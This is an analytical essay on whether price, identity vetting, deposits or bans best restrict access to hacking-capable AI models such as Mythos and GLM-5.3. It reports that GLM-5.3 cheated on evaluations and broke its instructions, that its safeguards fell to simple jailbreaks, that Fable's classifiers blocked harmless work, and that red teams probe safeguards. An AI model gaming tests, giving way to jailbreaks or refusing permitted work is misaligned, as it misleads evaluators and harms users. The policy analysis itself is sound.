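| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

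Cheaper models take longer to catch up on the long network attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, but the result fits the general pattern that cheaper models catch up first on easy work. An attacker who needs a model to work alone for hours may have to wait longer for a cheaper one than an attacker who needs help with a single step.

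The lag could be quite different for biology, since AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Other groups may match some specialised biology models with hardly any delay, because many can afford to train them. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

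### Has any open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot was about to release as an open-weight model, and it was clearly less capable than the best American models. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The gap in writing exploits was wider. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

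Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

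Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that malicious actors now had access to models similar to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free rival dangerous, but less reason to call it as capable as its own product. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), who worries less about open models, agreed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold.

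Barry's figure of six to seven months supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so by that measure an open-weight equivalent was not due in August but in October or early November. GLM-5.3's test scores may also overstate its abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions.

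The answer also depends on the skill, since Mythos Preview's lead was always less certain in finding flaws than in building exploits. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses that Anthropic had publicized, although reproducing a known result is easier than discovering it. GLM-5.3 can do the kind of exploit building that made Mythos Preview unusual, but probably less reliably.

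### How long was the window?

The Mythos series can't show how attackers respond to a price, but it can show how long a developer stays ahead.

OpenAI was already close behind when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. That day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month and ranked both it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Both models were well above AISI's trend, in which capability doubled every 4.7 months (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). By 23 June, a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had beaten even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

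| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 shows a similar jump in AISI's tests | April | Under 4 weeks |
| Anthropic launches Mythos 5 at a 60% lower price | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber beats Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | By 23 June | 11 weeks |
| Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3 | End of August | 20 weeks |

Buyers who passed every check had a second supplier within weeks. Criminals had to wait longer, because Anthropic kept its vetting and classifiers in place and OpenAI ran its own access programme. A price cut or a rival's launch ends that wait only if it makes the dangerous part of the capability available to them.

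How soon a cheaper model offers the same capability for misuse depends on the weakest safeguards among the available models. Tests for the research organisation FAR.AI, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), showed that safeguards vary greatly between developers. Someone refused by one model could therefore look for another that will help. GLM-5.3 made this easier. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

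Criminals therefore had to wait about five months for an equivalent model they could download if GLM-5.3 counts as equivalent, and perhaps seven if it doesn't. The wait could be shorter for a model that improves less on its predecessors. If a launch price stayed high for a year, it would exclude honest customers for at least five months after attackers could download an equivalent model.

An attacker can use an open-weight model without spending $200,000 on hardware, because cloud companies host these models and charge by the token. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Opus model.

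### Who gets a new capability first?

As the cost of a given capability falls, more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model each year. The developers who spend the most therefore keep moving ahead while others reach the capabilities those developers had earlier.

Suppose training a model with a new capability costs $100 million, and the cost falls 10-fold each year. A large company with $100 million gets the capability immediately, a smaller one with $1 million gets it after two years, and a research group with $10,000 gets it after four. When the smaller company gets the capability, the large company can use $100 million to train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

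In practice capabilities spread faster than this, because the model covers only training and assumes that people can use only AI systems they trained themselves. Someone with no training budget can rent GLM-5.3. Richer buyers still get access first. A state agency or a rich gang can pay for each new model as it appears, while a poor attacker gets last year's capability. A high launch price makes the poor attacker wait longer but doesn't delay the rich one.

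When attackers and defenders are each trying to outdo the other, even a small lead in model capability can help defenders a lot. For example, a company that scans its code with the newest model can find flaws before attackers using an older one do. But the lead loses its value at what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where a better model no longer gives better results in practice. If last year's model can already break into a server that nobody has updated, the attacker gains nothing from a newer one. Even then, defenders could run more copies of their model than the attackers can afford.

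Some harms favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Extra months help less against such a threat, unless people use the time for slower work such as stockpiling protective equipment.

### What can defenders finish in time?

Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with giving defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, test it and get users to install it. To fix 10,000 flaws in the 20 weeks before the release of GLM-5.3's weights, developers would have had to finish 500 a week.

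Each published fix also helps attackers, as the Windows tests showed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, and asked it to attack the current version of the browser. The model built web pages that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

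Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, and a similar sum on Chrome, which GLM-5.3 never compromised. Spread over six versions, the preparation brings the cost of each Firefox attack to nearly $18,000. But an attacker who reused the set-up, or got it from someone else, would pay only the $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so later attacks should be harder.

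These results suggest that fixes must reach users quickly. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. An organisation that installs updates every few months is exposed throughout, whether the developer's head start lasts five months or seven. A launch window helps most with flaws that defenders can find, fix and deliver updates for before it ends. It helps much less with flaws that researchers publish afterwards, because defenders must again install each new fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

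Some governments already seem to be planning for attackers to have these capabilities. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and larger. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users.

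Lambert doubts that the head start mattered as much as Anthropic suggested. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of new harm, and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Then a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, strained the teams that respond to attacks. Lambert still expected AI to speed up existing trouble more than to cause a catastrophe, but admitted he was nervous about that prediction.

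His comparison leaves out the months between April and August, which defenders spent using Mythos Preview to find flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. An attacker with a leaked copy of Mythos Preview in April would have faced software without any of the resulting fixes. A quiet September was therefore to be expected whether the window had worked or had never been needed.

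## Would identity checks, deposits or defender discounts separate users better than price?

A high launch price is hardest on defenders without much money. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies and governments rely on. Hospitals and small security teams have tight budgets too. At $500 a month, a researcher in one of the poorest countries would have to pay several times the average income there.

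Price also doesn't reflect how much a buyer would help others. A volunteer who fixes a flaw in a program that runs on a hundred million machines protects all of their owners, but can pay only what one person can afford. Anthropic seems to have considered this benefit when it chose partners for Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

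### Free credits for chosen defenders

Under Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to defenders it picked. At launch, these were eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. The full $100 million would average nearly $2 million each and pay for about 5,000 searches like the one of OpenBSD. Once the credits were used up, participants would pay the full launch price.

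Apple and Google could have paid that from the start, so the credits probably made more difference to the open-source groups. Anthropic also gave such groups $4 million in cash, 4% of the value of the credits. Credits help to find flaws and draft fixes, but they don't pay volunteers to review the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, starting with a small number of large grants.

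Leicht worries about everyone left off the April announcement's short list of American corporations, including start-ups and allied governments. He expects clean access to reach, at best, a few big start-ups that can afford lawyers and lobbyists, while everyone else uses limited products built on the model. Countries, too, would divide into those with access and those without. Among other remedies, he suggests that American allies offer cheap energy to data centres in return for guaranteed access.

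Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

### What a good filter does

A good filter burdens harmful users more than legitimate ones. Both groups pay the same price, so price couldn't separate the hospital from the gang when both valued a job at 80.

Suppose access is worth 80 to both the hospital and the gang, and the developer charges 45 and adds an identity check. The hospital spends the equivalent of 5 on paperwork. The gang has to forge documents and risk exposure, a burden it counts as 50. The hospital still gains 30 by buying, but the gang would lose 15, so it stays away. If the gang could borrow a real company's papers for 5, the check would add the same amount for both, and both would still buy.

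### Vetted access

A criminal has to fake the evidence that an identity check requires, most of which an honest security team already has. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers introduced in October. Each tier relaxes the hacking safeguards on Mythos and some other models.

| Tier | Work it allows | What applicants need | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations | Two days |
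| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations only; accreditation, certified testers or proof of past work | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only; authority to test such systems, and a review in collaboration with the US government | None |

An established testing firm can support a Red Team application by showing that it was recently credited with discovering a published flaw. A small firm without such a credit must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and show recent work for a client. A gang posing as a small firm would have to plan a year ahead or buy an existing company. But even a highly skilled researcher who works alone can't get beyond the lowest tier.

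Access through verification depends little on money. Applicants need a paid plan, but a verified individual on one of the larger flat-rate plans can use up to half of the weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable.

Several rules also make resale and theft harder. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. The higher tiers allow at most 75 or 25 users, depending on the tier, all from the team named in the application. Approved firms may not sell a product that lets their customers prompt the model.

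Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a separate programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed it with the US government to let professionals use Mythos 5.1 for research that Fable 5.1 blocks. At first, only American organisations had access.

OpenAI runs similar schemes. *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that reduces friction for defenders but still forbids them to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation. *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, a link to an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. A new laboratory with an honest purpose could struggle to qualify for either of the two biology schemes.

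### How often do the checks go wrong?

Anthropic gives target times for decisions but no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many honest applicants it refuses or how many criminals it approves. A writer for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon, but that was one person's experience with an earlier version of the programme. Red Team reviews now take longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and even two weeks is a long time for a company under attack. Applicants who fail can try again after seven days, which helps honest people who sent the wrong document but also lets impostors learn from their mistakes.

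Classifiers make mistakes too, and vetting is partly a way to correct them. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By the release of Fable 5.1, its cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in its programming tool, partly because Anthropic had started allowing searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports this drop only relative to the earlier safeguards, so it doesn't show how often the classifiers still block honest work.

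Even a mediocre identity check can separate users better than a high price. This example uses the invented market, where 10 crime groups caused most of the harm, and assumes that the check refuses or deters 5% of legitimate users and stops 90% of petty abusers, who rarely forge anything. The third and fourth rows differ only in how many crime groups the check stops.

| Filter | Legitimate users | Petty abusers | Crime groups | Total harm |
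|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a month, no check | 8,820 | 720 | 10 | 10,720 |
| $500 a month, no check | 4,500 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| $20 and a check that stops nine crime groups | 8,379 | 72 | 1 | 1,072 |
| $20 and a check that stops one crime group | 8,379 | 72 | 9 | 9,072 |

An identity check that stops only one of the ten groups prevents more harm than the $500 price and keeps nearly twice as many legitimate users. It does badly only if many legitimate users fail or refuse it. If half of them did, it would shut out about as many as the $500 price does.

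A developer can also restrict what customers get from a model instead of restricting who can use it. Since August, companies with an enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. This approach requires less vetting and suits a hospital with no security researchers. The list of flaws would still help a criminal who scanned somebody else's code, so the developer has to make sure that customers scan only their own.

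### Discounts for verified defenders

Once a developer has verified a defender, it can charge that defender less. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic offers academic and non-profit laboratories a discounted plan, and its *Expanding support for scientists* adds grants of up to $50,000 in credits per project.

A discount for defenders reduces the harm a high list price does to them, but it doesn't keep anyone out. A search the size of the OpenBSD one would cost about $6,400 at Mythos 5.2's price. If the developer raised the price fivefold and gave verified defenders 90% off, those defenders would pay about $3,200 for the same search and everyone else would pay about $32,000.

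The gap between those two prices would also tempt some defenders to resell their access. A grant with a fixed limit is safer than an unlimited discount, because a dishonest laboratory with $50,000 in credits can resell at most $50,000 worth of usage. The discounts also miss honest people who can't prove what they do. To qualify for Anthropic's laboratory plan, an applicant must lead research at an academic or non-profit institution, which excludes a self-taught programmer who maintains important software in their spare time.

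### Refundable deposits

A deposit could separate users without requiring them to prove their profession. The customer pays it before getting access and gets it back later unless the developer finds misuse. Anthropic's verification programme doesn't require a deposit, so the figures here are invented.

Let D be the deposit, r the cost of tying up the money and q the chance of losing it. The expected cost to a customer is then

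D × (r + q)

A deposit separates legitimate users from misusers only if misusers are much more likely to forfeit it, because both groups put down the same amount and face roughly the same cost of tying up the money. For a $10,000 deposit held for a year at 5%, that cost is $500.

| Chance that a misuser loses it | Chance that an honest user loses it | Expected cost to a misuser | Expected cost to an honest user |
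|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | $6,500 | $550 |
| 10% | 0.5% | $1,500 | $550 |
| 60% | 10% | $6,500 | $1,500 |
| 10% | 10% | $1,500 | $1,500 |

With good detection and few mistakes, the deposit costs a misuser about twelve times as much as an honest user. In the last row, it separates the two no better than a $1,500 fee.

The ransomware gang in the earlier budget example could spend $5,500 on tokens but needed only $500 worth, leaving a surplus of $5,000. A $10,000 deposit would deter it if the chance of detection were 60%, but not if it were 10%. At 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $50,000, which a rich gang could raise easily but many small security teams couldn't.

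Even if the developer rarely misjudges a customer, most of the people who lose their deposits could be innocent. If 10,000 customers paid deposits and 10 of them were misusers, then at the rates in the table's first row, the developer would correctly take 6 deposits and wrongly take about 50. Nearly nine in ten of the people who lost their money would be innocent. Many of them would probably be penetration testers, whose ordinary work looks like an attack. Customers would need an independent appeal process, and the money should go to a third party, because a developer that kept it would profit from finding misuse.

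A deposit may also be returned before anyone traces the misuse. A ransomware victim may take weeks to discover a break-in, and investigators may need longer to connect it to an account. If customers can withdraw their deposits after a month, the gang may have its money back by then. And if someone uses a stolen account, the deposit at risk belongs to the account's owner.

One clear advantage of deposits over vetting is that the customer could stay anonymous. A researcher who won't send a passport to an American company could put down a deposit instead.

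### Bans turn a single price into a repeated cost

An attacker pays a launch fee once. But if the developer watches for misuse and closes offending accounts, the attacker has to pay again for each new account. An honest customer normally pays only once, so bans make even a small fee or a short delay fall mostly on misusers.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate this burden. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper's example covers a hypothetical AI assistant and novices with less than $30,000 each, who might spend weeks or months trying to cause large-scale harm. It measures how much time they would be willing to spend, rather than how much money.

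The developer hires a red team, people paid to attack the system, and gives them a set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each member gets answered and how long that takes. When testers would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds time to their scores instead of banning them, because a ban would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. To decide how much time to add, it runs a separate "ban evaluation", in which other testers try to get round the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts estimate the time for illegal methods that testers can't try.

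The developer then uses two curves to estimate the risk. One relates the time a novice spends to the chance of success, and safeguards shift it towards longer times. The other shows how many novices would keep going for a given length of time. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how much the identity check matters. Of 100 novices, 60 would give up after a month, 30 after 100 days and 10 after a year. The project takes 60 days with an unprotected model, so 40 could finish it. Jailbreaking adds 20 days, which stops none of those 40. Each novice also loses eight accounts along the way.

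- If a new account takes an hour to open, the bans add one working day and 40 novices can still finish.
- If identity checks stretch that to five days, the bans add 40 days. The project now takes 120 days and only 10 novices can finish.

Bans are harsher when users also lose money. Over eight bans, someone with less than $30,000 would lose $8,000 if each ban forfeited a $1,000 deposit, compared with $160 if each account carried a $20 fee.

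Clymer and colleagues also suggest that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever they become cheap enough for a novice to afford. The high price that acts as a safeguard here is the price of getting round the protections, not the price of the model.

This approach does not address well-funded attackers, because the safety case assumes that all the added risk comes from novices. No one can yet check it against real attackers. Resellers also weaken it, because they are banned in place of their customers.

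### When the government decides who gets access

In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use new models, and when. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

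In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government probably relied on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But it is far from clear that those rules cover someone who only uses a model over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

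Amazon researchers had found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described it as a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one exploit in the report. If so, withdrawing Fable removed little that attackers couldn't get from other models.

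The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement inconvenienced honest users.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also launched under restrictions, on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government approved each one. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from defenders, among others, and should not become the norm. The top version cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, less than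 Fable 5, but only the partners could buy it. By 8 July the administration had cleared it for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Both restrictions lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for much defensive work. Nationality is also a poor way to sort users, because it shuts out British hospitals along with foreign criminals and still admits American ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the withdrawal, so foreign customers who lost Fable soon had another option. A short list of approved partners sorts users better than nationality does, but only if officials choose the partners for good reasons.

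### Privacy and false identities

Identity checks create risks for honest people. An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme must have a government ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. By default, Anthropic also keeps participants' data to look for misuse. Companies with trade secrets and researchers who fear their own governments have good reason to hesitate before applying.

One reply is that most people don't need the programme. Anyone can use the generally available models to review code and fix known problems, so the loss of privacy falls mainly on those who want fewer safeguards. Developers can also reduce that loss. Anthropic, for example, is introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets but relies on customers to report their own employees.

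Forgery is a stronger objection, because it helps the same attackers whom price fails to stop. A state can set up a real company with real staff, and a poor person may lend a passport for a fee. Abuse is common on China's .cn domains despite identity checks. Checks can also fail without forgery. NSO's customers were governments, and the people who got into Mythos Preview on launch day came in through a supplier.

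Still, a false identity is usually harder to replace than money. A gang with $100,000 can pay a $500 fee 200 times, but it may not be able to find 200 companies that are a year old and have certified testers. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, to a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. None of this would stop an intelligence agency, so developers have to keep monitoring customers after approving them.

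### Favouritism and self-interest

A price is at least the same for rivals and critics as for friends, while vetting lets someone choose who gets access. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say in decisions about access.

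Favouritism in choosing trusted partners matters more when the government is involved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the hypothetical example of an administration that declares the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Outsiders would find such favouritism hard to detect if the rules were secret. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the actual administration finished its framework for new models in August and had still not published it by mid-October.

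Published criteria would help, and Anthropic's programme has them for its two lower tiers. They let an applicant see which certificates count and complain if a rival got in with less. An independent body that handled appeals would help more. Anthropic has suggested that a third party bringing together companies and governments might be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

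Developers can also use safety as an excuse for commercial decisions, such as saving scarce chips or keeping out competitors who want to distil the model. Free credits cost the developer less than their face value if its prices exceed its running costs, and they get defenders used to its products. The filter can still stop a gang whatever the developer's motive. The motive matters more for how long the restrictions last. A developer that cares about safety should be willing to publish its error rates and say what would lead it to open access, while one protecting its market has reason to keep both vague.

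### Where price still helps

Price adds little to an effective identity check. In the invented market, raising the fee from $20 to $100 after the check would remove the last 72 petty abusers and reduce total harm by 72 units, but it would also drive away 684 legitimate users. The remaining crime groups would still pay because the increase is trivial to them.

Price is more useful where identity checks are weak or absent. Most customers of a general model will never verify their profession, but a small charge for each new account would stop banned users from returning for free. A charge per token still deters low-margin bulk misuse, whoever the customer claims to be. Fees can also pay for staff to review applications, which would shorten the wait for applicants with urgent needs, such as hospitals.

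A developer could therefore charge everyone a modest price, ask for proof of identity before relaxing any safeguards, and give verified defenders credits up to a fixed limit. The price could then be low enough for a small charity to pay.
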